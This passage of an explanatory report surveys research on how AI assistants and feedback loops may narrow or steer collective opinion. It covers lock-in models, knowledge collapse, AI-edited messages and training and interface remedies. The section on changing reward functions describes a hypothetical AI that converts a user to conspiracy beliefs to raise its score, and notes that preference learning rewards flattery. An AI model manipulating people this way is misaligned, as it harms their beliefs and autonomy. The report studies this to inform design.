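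With *N* − 1 users and one AI, lock-in depends on whether (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ exceeds 1, where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the trust in each direction between a user and the AI. With 100 users (*N* = 101) and trust of 0.1 each way, a one-unit rise in every user's confidence raises the AI's confidence by 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. This in turn raises each user's confidence by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, the same as the original rise, so this example is exactly at the threshold.

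| Trust each way | Units returned for each unit sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Beliefs approach the truth, but people become overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Beliefs settle on a false value |

In the last row, one unit of confidence grows almost 14,000-fold in 50 trips around the loop, which take 100 rounds. By then, each user has only 100 units of private evidence. A new measurement at that point has almost no effect on what anyone believes.

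The false value can be close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove only that beliefs have no chance of converging on exactly the right number. If trust is 0.11 and the AI makes no measurements, their equations imply that the final error is typically about 2% of the error in a single measurement, because the early beliefs already average out many users' independent mistakes. The loop is more dangerous if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, or if the facts change later. For example, if demand for the route doubles after the group has settled on an estimate, new passenger counts will hardly change the estimate.

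### What happens when the assumptions change

The users in this model never talk to each other. Letting them talk would not prevent lock-in if they also treated each other's reports as independent, because they would have more ways to reinforce each other's confidence. Mentioning their sources could help. A resident who learns that five neighbours all got the same figure from the chatbot has reason to count it once.

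Users also don't know that the AI learned from them, and the double counting depends on this. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. In a simulation where an AI's report came back through people who added no evidence, the training reduced the resulting drift in the models' beliefs by 65% to 77% for one model family and 79% to 91% for another. People might find this correction harder because a chatbot's answer rarely shows which parts came from its users.

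In the human version of the model, the AI only combines users' beliefs, whereas real systems can also run code, check proofs and read measurements. Qiu and colleagues list these abilities and human fact-checking among the forces that could prevent lock-in, but leave open how they would interact with the loop. In the model's equations, giving the AI its own measurements would not prevent lock-in, because evidence accumulates steadily while circulating confidence grows exponentially. Independent evidence would have to reduce the weight the AI gives to popular belief, as a proof checker does when it rejects a faulty proof no matter how many people accept it.

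The number of users matters less than the formula implies. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would exceed the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each member less as a group grows. If the AI averages users' confidence instead of adding it up, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in requires *λ*₂ to exceed 1 for a group of any size. This means users must give the AI's report more weight than its stated confidence warrants.

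### Simulated agents and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. Their 100 agents all ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, and started with opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included population decline and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier from the US Supreme Court. In each of 200 rounds, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their opinions. Another model rated each agent's opinion from 0 to 1.

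The agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps with a combined average of about 0.5 and ended close together at around 0.9. The result held across eight runs.

This simulation shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but agents that share a model may agree too easily, as Shao's did. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether new evidence would change their final opinions. Adding a comparison run in which the authority gives advice without reading the agents' opinions would show how much of the convergence comes from the loop and how much from the model's leanings.

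To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. A language model listed the concepts in the messages, and software arranged them in a tree from general to specific. The variety score is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if, for every pair of concepts from the messages, the smallest branch containing both has 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

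Over the year, variety on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The site switched to a new version of a model three times in the data, and the researchers compared the trend before and after each switch. They looked for a sudden change of slope because most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches.

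The result was less consistent on other measures. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, three of the six measures showed declines that could easily be due to chance, and a fourth suggested an increase. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates linked updates to lower variety, but only two were statistically significant.

Even a definite drop after an update wouldn't prove that the loop caused it. Besides what it learned from recent users, a new version can differ in its knowledge, the length of its answers and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask next. Also, the measure is based on the subjects people raise with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who starts using a chatbot for spreadsheets will mention fewer political ideas without having changed their views. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and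 call for randomised trials.

Models may also be widening the range of claims that users see. Wright and colleagues present the growing variety of models' claims as evidence that knowledge is not steadily narrowing.

### How cheap answers can narrow shared knowledge

A community can lose rare ideas without becoming certain of anything false. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. For example, a city's archive might still hold a report on opening school buses to other passengers, but the report is useless if every planner assumes the archive holds nothing new.

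In Peterson's simulation, 25 people spend 100 rounds learning about the world. The truth is a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the edges. In each round, people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper one from an AI, or do neither. The AI's samples come only from the middle, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which cuts off more than 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 samples.

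In the simulation, people earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as others neglect it, and people who notice can profit by looking for it. The simulation tests whether this incentive is strong enough to stop the collapse.

With the default settings it isn't. On a scale where 0 means that public knowledge matches the truth and 1 means no overlap, the distance is 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. It rises to 0.22 when they are 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when they are half price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is about 4.4 times.)

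Three other settings affect the outcome:

- **How much the AI leaves out.** If it omits only what lies more than two standard deviations from the average, there is very little effect.
- **How fast people learn what rare knowledge is worth.** Quick learners can make up for a fairly large discount.
- **Whether new generations arrive.** By default, every ten rounds a new generation takes current public knowledge to be the full range and searches only within it. Without this turnover, knowledge loses its edges but does not keep narrowing.

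A generation can also stand for a step in a chain of AI systems, as when an AI summarizes an AI-written article that drew on an AI-edited encyclopedia. Each system uses the previous step's output as if it were complete.

Peterson's results describe what would happen under certain conditions, which may not hold. Nobody has measured how much real models leave out on this scale. The cut-off in the simulation is also absolute, whereas Zhang and colleagues recovered much of a model's lost variety by asking for several answers at once. People can also notice when an answer doesn't work. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit unless people learned for themselves when a copied answer failed.

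*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* uses the same term for a different process. When people work out their own problems, they also add a little to what their community knows. An AI agent that solves the problem for them removes their reason to try, so the community's knowledge stops growing. In MIT's summary of the model, fairly accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI does harm, and once shared knowledge drops below a critical level, learning and knowledge decline together.

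*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which the original paper doesn't measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs AI found in 2026.

### When AI rewrites the messages people send each other

Many people receive AI-edited text without using a chatbot, because someone else's post or email passed through one. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied this by extending the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists have used since 1990 to describe how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly averages their initial view with what they hear from others:

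*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s* *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *s*) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at step *t*, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). *s* is the weight they give to their initial view, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person *j*. *f* is the change the AI makes to each message. Without AI, *f* leaves messages as they are.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5, everyone keeps a weight of 0.25 on their initial view, and the AI moves every message up by 0.1. After one step, the average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.575. People now write from higher opinions and the AI raises their messages again, so the next average is about 0.63. The average eventually settles at 0.8, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 is also 0.8, so adding 0.1 to each message ends up raising the average opinion by 0.3.

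That example is a limiting case, since an AI can't add 0.1 to a message that already stands at 0.95. In the paper's formula, the AI instead pulls each message part of the way toward a fixed position:

long-run shift = *b* (1 − *s*) / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)]

Here *b* is the average change from rewriting everyone's initial opinion once, and *m* is the weight a rewritten message gives the writer's opinion. As *m* approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the example. If *m* is 0.8 and the AI pulls messages toward 1, *b* is still 0.1, but the average moves by only about 0.19. If people give their initial opinion at least half the weight, the long-run shift never exceeds *b*.

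The formula assumes that everyone gives their initial view the same weight, that each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, and that AI edits every message. Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed these conditions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60% of users let AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off change.

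To find realistic values for the AI's edits, the researchers had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. When improving posts, one model, Gemma 3, shifted them toward support on every topic tested except atheism. Software rated the opinions, and it may sometimes have scored livelier wording as stronger support. The researchers also didn't measure how readers reacted. If people learn to discount the enthusiasm of AI-polished posts, as Conlon and Schwardmann think they discount a chatbot's flattery, the shift would be smaller.

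A platform's instructions to its chatbot can also create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the writer's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The bias was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

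The AI in this model never changes, but *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies a platform that retrains. The platform predicts each person's opinion from what they last said and shows them matching content, and people then talk to one another. In the simplest version, where everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally easy to influence, the average opinion is the same as it would be without the platform, but opinions move closer together.

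Suppose two people have initial views of 0 and 1. While talking, each gives equal weight to the other person's view and to the view they brought to the conversation. Without the platform, their opinions settle 0.33 apart. If the platform's prediction makes up half of the view they bring to each conversation, the gap narrows to 0.20. If it makes up 90%, the gap narrows to about 0.05. The gap approaches zero only as that share approaches 100%. It narrows because each prediction carries the compromise from the last conversation into the next one.

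A biased editor can therefore shift opinion, while even an accurate predictor can make opinions converge without an overall shift. Feedback loops can also drive groups apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulated 5,000 users and four similar models. When users chose models that suited their politics and each model learned from its own users, small initial differences could grow. Pooling feedback from all users suppressed this growth.

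But relying on a single model has a drawback too. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained the models on their own output ten times. A single dominant model deteriorated faster than a diverse group.

### Designing a study that runs for years

A long-running study has to separate the effects of repeated use, updates to the model, and training on users' own words. Several cities could run such a study together by building an assistant into their consultation forms and fine-tuning it on earlier replies. They should assign whole cities at random, because neighbours read and repeat each other's words.

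| Group of towns | Assistant in the form | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | |
| B | The same version throughout | B with A: repeated use |
| C | Regular updates, with no training on these towns' replies | C with B: other changes to the model |
| D | The same updates, plus training on the towns' own replies | D with C: the loop |

Each group needs many towns, since a local event such as a bus strike can change opinion across a whole town. AI companies could run a similar trial by keeping an old version of a chatbot available and randomly choosing who receives the new one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

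Residents of group A will still use other chatbots and read text that AI helped to write, so comparing A with B measures the effect of extra access. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that AI assisted with up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether any AI-free baseline still exists. Consultation replies from before ChatGPT offer an older baseline, but opinions may have changed for other reasons. The cities should also record how many residents use the assistant, how often they follow its suggestions, and which other chatbots they use.

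Every six months, the same residents would answer a survey without the assistant. The investigators would calculate the average opinion, how much opinions differ, and the effective number of ideas, and keep a list of rare proposals and who made them. By following the same people, they could tell whether someone who once proposed using school buses had changed their mind or stopped replying. They would also need to count ideas that nobody had at the start, or they could not tell if new ideas had stopped appearing.

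Detecting changes in rare views requires large samples. A simple comparison needs about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a view has fallen from 2% of people to 1%. Randomising by town raises that number, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another.

To test for lock-in, the investigators would give every town the same new evidence, such as a passenger count that contradicts the popular view. If people in group D change their minds less than people in group C who began with the same opinion, the loop has made that opinion harder to dislodge. The investigators could then remove the assistant from some group D towns and keep surveying them to see whether the missing ideas come back.

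## Designing models and interfaces that leave room for unusual ideas

When tests show that an assistant is losing unusual ideas, a designer can change the model's training, how software prompts it, or what users see and do. Warning users is a weaker option because warnings failed to protect people from slanted autocomplete.

A remedy can improve the model without helping the people who use it. Suppose a redesigned chatbot proposes opening idle school buses to passengers in one answer in ten, up from one in a thousand. The model's answers are now more varied, but residents' replies won't be if nearly everyone still picks the suggestion of more frequent services. Even if some replies mention school buses, a resident with a stranger idea of her own may leave it out because she expects people to laugh at it. A city therefore has to measure how varied the model's answers and residents' replies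 are, and whether residents feel able to state an unusual view. Researchers have tested most remedies only on the model's answers.

### Training a model to keep minority answers

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose for the way preference learning enlarges majorities, leaves *β* to control only the pull toward the reference model and gives variety its own setting, *α*. Training then maximises

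Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) + *α* *H*(*π*) − *β* *H*(*π*, *π*₀)

As before, *r* is an answer's score, *π* the model's probabilities and *π*₀ the reference model's. *H*(*π*) is the entropy of the model's answers. *H*(*π*, *π*₀) is the cross-entropy, −Σ *π*(*y*) ln *π*₀(*y*), which is higher when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. If *α* equals *β*, the last two terms add up to the usual KL penalty. For two answers, where a share *p* of raters prefers *y* to *y*′, the maximum is at

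*π*(*y*)/*π*(*y*′) = [*π*₀(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*′)]^(*β*/*α*) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*α*)

The table shows this formula's results when *β* is 0.1. In the middle column, 80% of raters prefer an answer that the reference model gives half the time. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 40% of raters prefer the school-bus proposal but the reference model makes it in only one answer in 50.

| *α* | Answer that 80% prefer | School-bus proposal |
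|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 99.9999% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 17% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% |

At *α* = 1, the model reproduces the raters' 80/20 split, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. The school-bus proposal reaches 31% instead of 40% because the reference model still lowers its share.

Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, but it increases the risk of an odd choice at every token, and one odd token can spoil the rest of a text. Soft Preference Learning, developed by Slocum and colleagues, changes the probabilities of whole answers but keeps their order, so the answer that raters liked best remains the most likely. When the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, one written at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning, with *α* at twice *β*, produced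 readable stories with more varied characters.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small model, and paired three measures of quality with three of variety. In all nine combinations, the method offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature, and in six it beat the other sampling methods they tried. Quality still fell at high settings, and the best results came from values of *α* between *β* and 1. Ordinary training did better on easy and medium mathematics problems, and the new method was ahead only on hard ones, where a model that gets many attempts gains from trying different approaches.

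Proportional representation also depends on whose preferences the developer collects. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review that argues for different kinds of chatbot, cites an analysis of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Of these raters, 89% had been to university and 53% were Southeast Asian. A model that matched their views perfectly could still misrepresent a city's residents. It would also show rare answers to few people. If 2% of raters prefer an idea and the model offers it 2% of the time, about 980 of 1,000 residents who each ask once will not see it.

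### Changing the examples a model learns from

Diverse Preference Optimization keeps the same formula but changes the pairs of answers the model learns from. The model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, and a second model scores their quality. Lanchantin and colleagues then train the model to prefer the rarest of the good answers to the most common of the bad ones, whereas ordinary training would teach it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

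In one of their tests, they asked for 10,000 invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. GPT-4o gave only 38 different jobs. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model they later trained, used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After the new training, an average of 54% of its names, cities and jobs were distinct, compared with 8.5% after an equivalent version of ordinary preference training.

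Lanchantin and colleagues also tested story variety by having models list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. Their method increased variety by 74.6% compared with ordinary preference training and lowered the quality score by 6.4%. When the original Llama model turned the lists into paragraphs, those produced at the same threshold had about 15% more distinct words and a quality score about 2% lower. Counting words can't show whether the plots differed. The quality filter is also a weakness, because a scoring model with typicality bias could reject an unusual proposal before its rarity counts in its favour.

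*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on data in which many answers are valid, such as different people's opinions, poems in the same form or random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each one. Because the order is random, the model predicts best when it gives every plausible answer roughly the right probability.

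On 22 tasks with checkable answers, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained this way produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the standard instruction-trained version. The method also brought models closer to target distributions, most of them taken from people's answers. It did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about as well in 10 and worse in one.

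However, the new models did worse than standard ones on general tests and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may have to keep separate models for giving one best answer and for giving a range of answers. A city could use one to suggest ideas and the other to tidy up the replies.

Some newer methods are meant to avoid this choice. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which special tokens indicate which kind of answer the model should produce. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a finished model to their state before the later training stages. In all three model families tested, the restored models gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the finished models did, and most of the answers were still valid.

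### Asking for several answers at once

Most organisations that use a chatbot can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Verbalized Sampling, the technique behind the earlier results from Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model to give several answers and estimate the probability of each. Software can then pick one of the answers at random. A version of the prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes the instruction to "randomly sample the responses from the full distribution".

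Suppose a city's software asks for five ways to improve the buses and receives this list.

| Proposal | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| More frequent buses | 50% |
| Lower fares | 30% |
| New routes | 10% |
| Better shelters | 6% |
| Rides on idle school buses | 4% |

If the software shows each of 1,000 residents one proposal, chosen according to these probabilities, about 40 will see the school-bus idea. If it gives all five proposals an equal chance, about 200 will. Showing the whole list lets everyone see the idea, but if the model writes much the same list each time, everyone gets the same five ideas. An auditor should therefore compare lists from different conversations as well as the proposals within each list.

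The probabilities are the model's estimates and don't reliably measure how many residents want each option, so it would be a mistake to display them as if they do. Writing five answers also takes about five times as much computing as writing one of the same length.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87% when asked for probabilities too. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which puts the request in the model's standing instructions, covered 78%, and removing the probabilities from that prompt made almost no difference. Most of the benefit may come from having the model write its answers together, so that it can avoid repeating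 itself.

Another approach is to vary the plan but not the writing. *Gacha Decoding* describes a method in which the model drafts a short plan at a high temperature, then writes the full answer at a normal one, so an unusual plan can still lead to fluent text. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the language in which a model reasons, and reports that the model's answers covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values.

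Rewording the request also helps, though it is less clear that it produces new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, all chosen in advance, on 12 topics and 15 models. One cast the model as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. A company can put such wording in a chatbot's standing instructions so that users don't have to reword their requests themselves.

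All five wordings raised the effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in. The poet instruction raised it by an average of 66% within individual models and by 175% across all the models together. The poet instruction also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers can't explain the increase.

The results were weaker when ideas were counted. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could assign to a single idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might be too original or too muddled to classify, and the researchers didn't test quality. A city that tries this should have people read the unclassified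 answers before concluding that the rewording worked.

### Showing people which answers are common

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a writing tool that shows users which answers a model tends to give. It works in three steps:

1. The tool asks the model the user's question 12 times and finds the centre of the answers' embeddings and the phrases they share.
2. It draws a map of the answers, with a yellow zone where they cluster.
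3. The user moves a slider to choose how far from that cluster a new answer should be.

To move away from the cluster, the tool compares a larger model's scores for the next token with a smaller model's and computes

new score = larger model's score − *λ* × smaller model's score

Here *λ* is the slider's setting. The tool penalises tokens most when both models give them a high probability, and it also penalises words from the shared phrases. It blocks tokens to which the larger model gives a very low probability, because the text became gibberish without this and some smaller controls.

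On average, moving the slider from 0 to 1.2 increased the distance from the centre from 0.18 to 0.33, while the text's similarity to the user's request fell from 0.56 to 0.48. The slider stops at 1.5, but Khan and Wester also tested higher values. In creative tasks, the average distance between the tool's answers rose from 0.40 to 0.50 at a setting of 1.2, but fell to 0.42 at 2.4, so pushing answers very far from the usual ones can make them more alike.

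Sixteen people who used AI for creative tasks then rated texts from the tool and from ordinary sampling, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated texts from the tool's strong setting as more useful than ordinary ones (3.6 against 3.1) and more coherent (3.9 against 3.5). The strong setting also scored higher for originality (3.4 against 2.9), but that difference was not statistically significant. Eleven people said they would use the strong setting's text for at least two of the three tasks, and three said the same of the ordinary text.

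Three participants were not persuaded. One disliked everything the AI wrote, whatever the setting. Another wanted to see which answers were common but preferred to come up with different ones without the AI. The third wondered whether people who all relied on AI to avoid the consensus would end up saturated with the AI's alternatives. The results at 2.4 partly support this worry. Most of the 16 participants also said they would refuse an original text if it didn't read well.

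Before anyone explained the map, only four people understood that its yellow zone marked common answers, while six thought it marked the best ones. This misreading could push people toward common answers, even though the map was meant to encourage unusual ideas. Labelling the zone "common AI answers" would help, and would also make clear that it doesn't show what other residents think.

The study shows that people may welcome more varied text from a model. Participants rated finished texts instead of writing their own, so the study can't show whether the tool would make a group's writing more varied.

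The earlier experiment with plots written in ten personas is better evidence on that. Giving writers different suggestions kept their stories about as varied as those written without help.

### Interfaces with several voices

In their review, Ghosh and colleagues propose showing the user competing answers from several AI personas side by side. Their mock-up has a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. They argue that users given a single polished answer have nothing to compare it with, and that conflicting answers make them do some of the thinking. The designer has to decide how many personas to show, how far they should disagree, and whether users can add their own. Drawing on video games, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people can follow at most about three to five voices.

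A panel of personas can show every resident a rare idea, however little support it has. Under proportional representation, a model gives most residents the majority's idea and only a few a rare one. The panel suits residents who want to know the options, but if the city counted the personas' views as a sample of public opinion, it would greatly overstate support for the rare idea.

The proposal has not been tested in a user trial, and related research gives reasons for caution. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. If the personas all lean the same way, they may add to the pressure to conform. They may also be similar despite their different names, since one model usually plays them all. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and colleagues (2024) in which agents that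 discussed a task with one another gave more original answers than a single agent that switched between personas.

Users might also tire of comparing answers from four personas, which takes longer than reading one answer, and they may learn to ignore a sceptic who objects to everything. A trial should therefore run for several weeks and record which personas people still read at the end.

### Writing first, and assistants that ask questions

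A simpler change is to keep the assistant off until the user has written something. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest why this could work, since autocomplete often supplied an idea before people had finished searching their own memories. Ghosh and colleagues describe a design by Ye and colleagues (2026) that requires users to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments.

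Having people write down their views before they use an assistant won't stop it from influencing them. Everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated a leaning before the chat, and the two sides still moved closer together. Writing first also has side effects, because explaining a view to an AI interviewer made people's answers slightly more extreme. Its clearest advantage for a consultation is that it leaves a record of each person's original words. If a resident writes "let us ride the school buses" and the assistant turns this into a request for more frequent services, the city can ask her which one she meant.

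A trial could randomly assign residents either to write a few lines before the assistant appears or to have it from the start. Judges would count the ideas in the final replies, and the city would record how many people gave up. A blank box may put off people who find writing hard, and losing their replies could remove a greater number of unusual views than the assistant would.

An assistant can also ask questions instead of making suggestions. If someone asks for help with the bus consultation, it might reply, "Which journey is hardest for you, and what have you seen that could fix it?" According to Ghosh and colleagues, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant of this kind with 94 university students, and those who used it scored higher on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that people searching with AI explored a broader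 range of topics when prompts asked them to reflect on their own thinking.

These results are encouraging, but better projects and broader searches don't show that a group produces more varied ideas. An assistant that asks everyone the same question could even steer them toward the same part of the problem. For example, a question about journeys will bring in few ideas about fares. The city could vary the opening question and check whether the topics of the replies change with it.

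The city could also test directly whether people feel able to state an unusual view. A week before the consultation, it could run an anonymous survey without AI and record each resident's ideas under a code number. It would then randomly assign the same people to different versions of the consultation form and count how many of their unusual ideas reappear. It would also ask anyone who dropped an idea whether they had forgotten it, changed their mind or expected others to dismiss it. An interface that offers ten original suggestions would do badly on this test if residents replaced their own unusual ideas with the AI's.

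### Giving agents room to explore

An agent that chooses on someone's behalf needs different remedies. In experiments by Matz and colleagues, choosing one item at a time narrowed the range of genres, which suggests that agents should choose in batches. An agent that picks a film every Friday could instead plan two months of Fridays at once, check the range of genres, and let the user swap any of the films. The agent will miss new releases and changes of mood unless it revises the list.

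Matz and colleagues suggest a control over exploration, which could reserve some choices for things outside the user's habits. Suppose an agent would pick eight thrillers and two comedies from a service with four genres, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.36. With exploration set to 20%, it would replace two thrillers with one film from each missing genre, raising the entropy to 0.79. The user might hate both new films, so a test should record enjoyment as well as breadth. It should also count how many films different users' selections have in common.

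Agents could also ask users what they want when unsure, but this requires them to recognize when they are unsure. Sorensen and colleagues had models predict individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The standard version of Gemma 3 was right about 40% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. After Spectrum Tuning, the difference was less than one point. An agent with well-calibrated confidence could book the usual hotel when it is 95% sure and ask when it is 50% sure. An agent that is always confident would never ask, so it would miss the user's less typical wishes every time.

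### Matching the remedy to the failure

The right remedy depends on where the earlier tests found the loss.

| What the test found | What to try | How to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one idea but can list others | Ask for several answers, or reword the standing instructions | Count ideas over many fresh conversations, and have people rate quality |
| The base model offers an idea, but the finished model almost never does | Soft Preference Learning, Diverse Preference Optimization or Spectrum Tuning | Put the same questions to the old and new versions, and check general ability |
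| No version of the model offers the idea | Add newer or local text, or web search | Ask again without mentioning the idea |
| People's replies become more alike | Let people write first, or give them different suggestions | Run a randomised trial, and list the rare ideas in each group |
| People drop unusual ideas that they gave anonymously | Ask questions instead of suggesting, and don't show what is popular | Repeat the anonymous survey and count the ideas that reappear |
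| An agent's choices become narrower | Select in batches, and let users set exploration | Run as many choices as people will delegate, and record enjoyment |

A designer should make one change at a time so that the retest can show which change worked. The retest should include new questions as well as the original ones. A team that has spent a month getting its chatbot to mention school buses will find that it does, but the team also needs to know whether the chatbot would pass on an idea that nobody on the team has thought of.

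## Deciding which influence is acceptable and who should enforce the limits

An assistant influences people whether it suggests ten unusual ideas or repeats the popular one. People form many of their preferences while answering a question, so a ban on all influence would rule out paper questionnaires as well as chatbots.

An assistant told to serve only the preferences people already have can still influence them by helping to keep those preferences fixed. Suppose a resident says in January that she never takes the bus, and her assistant leaves buses out of its travel advice from then on. When a new route opens past her door in June, she doesn't hear about it and keeps driving. Someone therefore has to decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable and who should have the power to stop the others.

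### Which version of a person an AI should serve

Many training methods use a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they match what people want, and treat that rule as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. In their model, an AI's actions can alter a person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The same person may then score the same action differently. The total score is

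total = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the AI's action and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. Nobody can calculate this total without first choosing whose judgement to use: the person's at the start, at each step or at the end.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If he scores each theory as he sees it, ten of them total 800, while doing nothing scores zero, so an AI that plans ahead will convert him.

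| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues propose the test in the last row. An AI's plan passes only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. The test protects Bob, but it would also block most useful help, because some version of a person will object to almost anything.

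Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including judging the AI by how the person would have changed without it, and planning only one step ahead. Each objective either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious. Planning one step ahead, for example, favours clickbait because it counts the click but not the reader's later loss of trust. They liken standard preference learning to judging the AI by the person's preferences at the end, because raters score an answer after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them.

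### Five limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that an AI will change what people want, and they set five limits on how it may do so rather than choosing one version of the person.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a consultation assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't come into lasting conflict | It talks a parent who wants to be home for dinner into backing a cheaper but slower route |
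| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back, supports what happened | The parent later regrets the reply |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline | It turns a mild opponent into a strong supporter in one sitting |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the preference don't grow | It invents passenger numbers |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | An AI that is unsure what someone wants keeps their options open | It writes a full reply after one vague remark |

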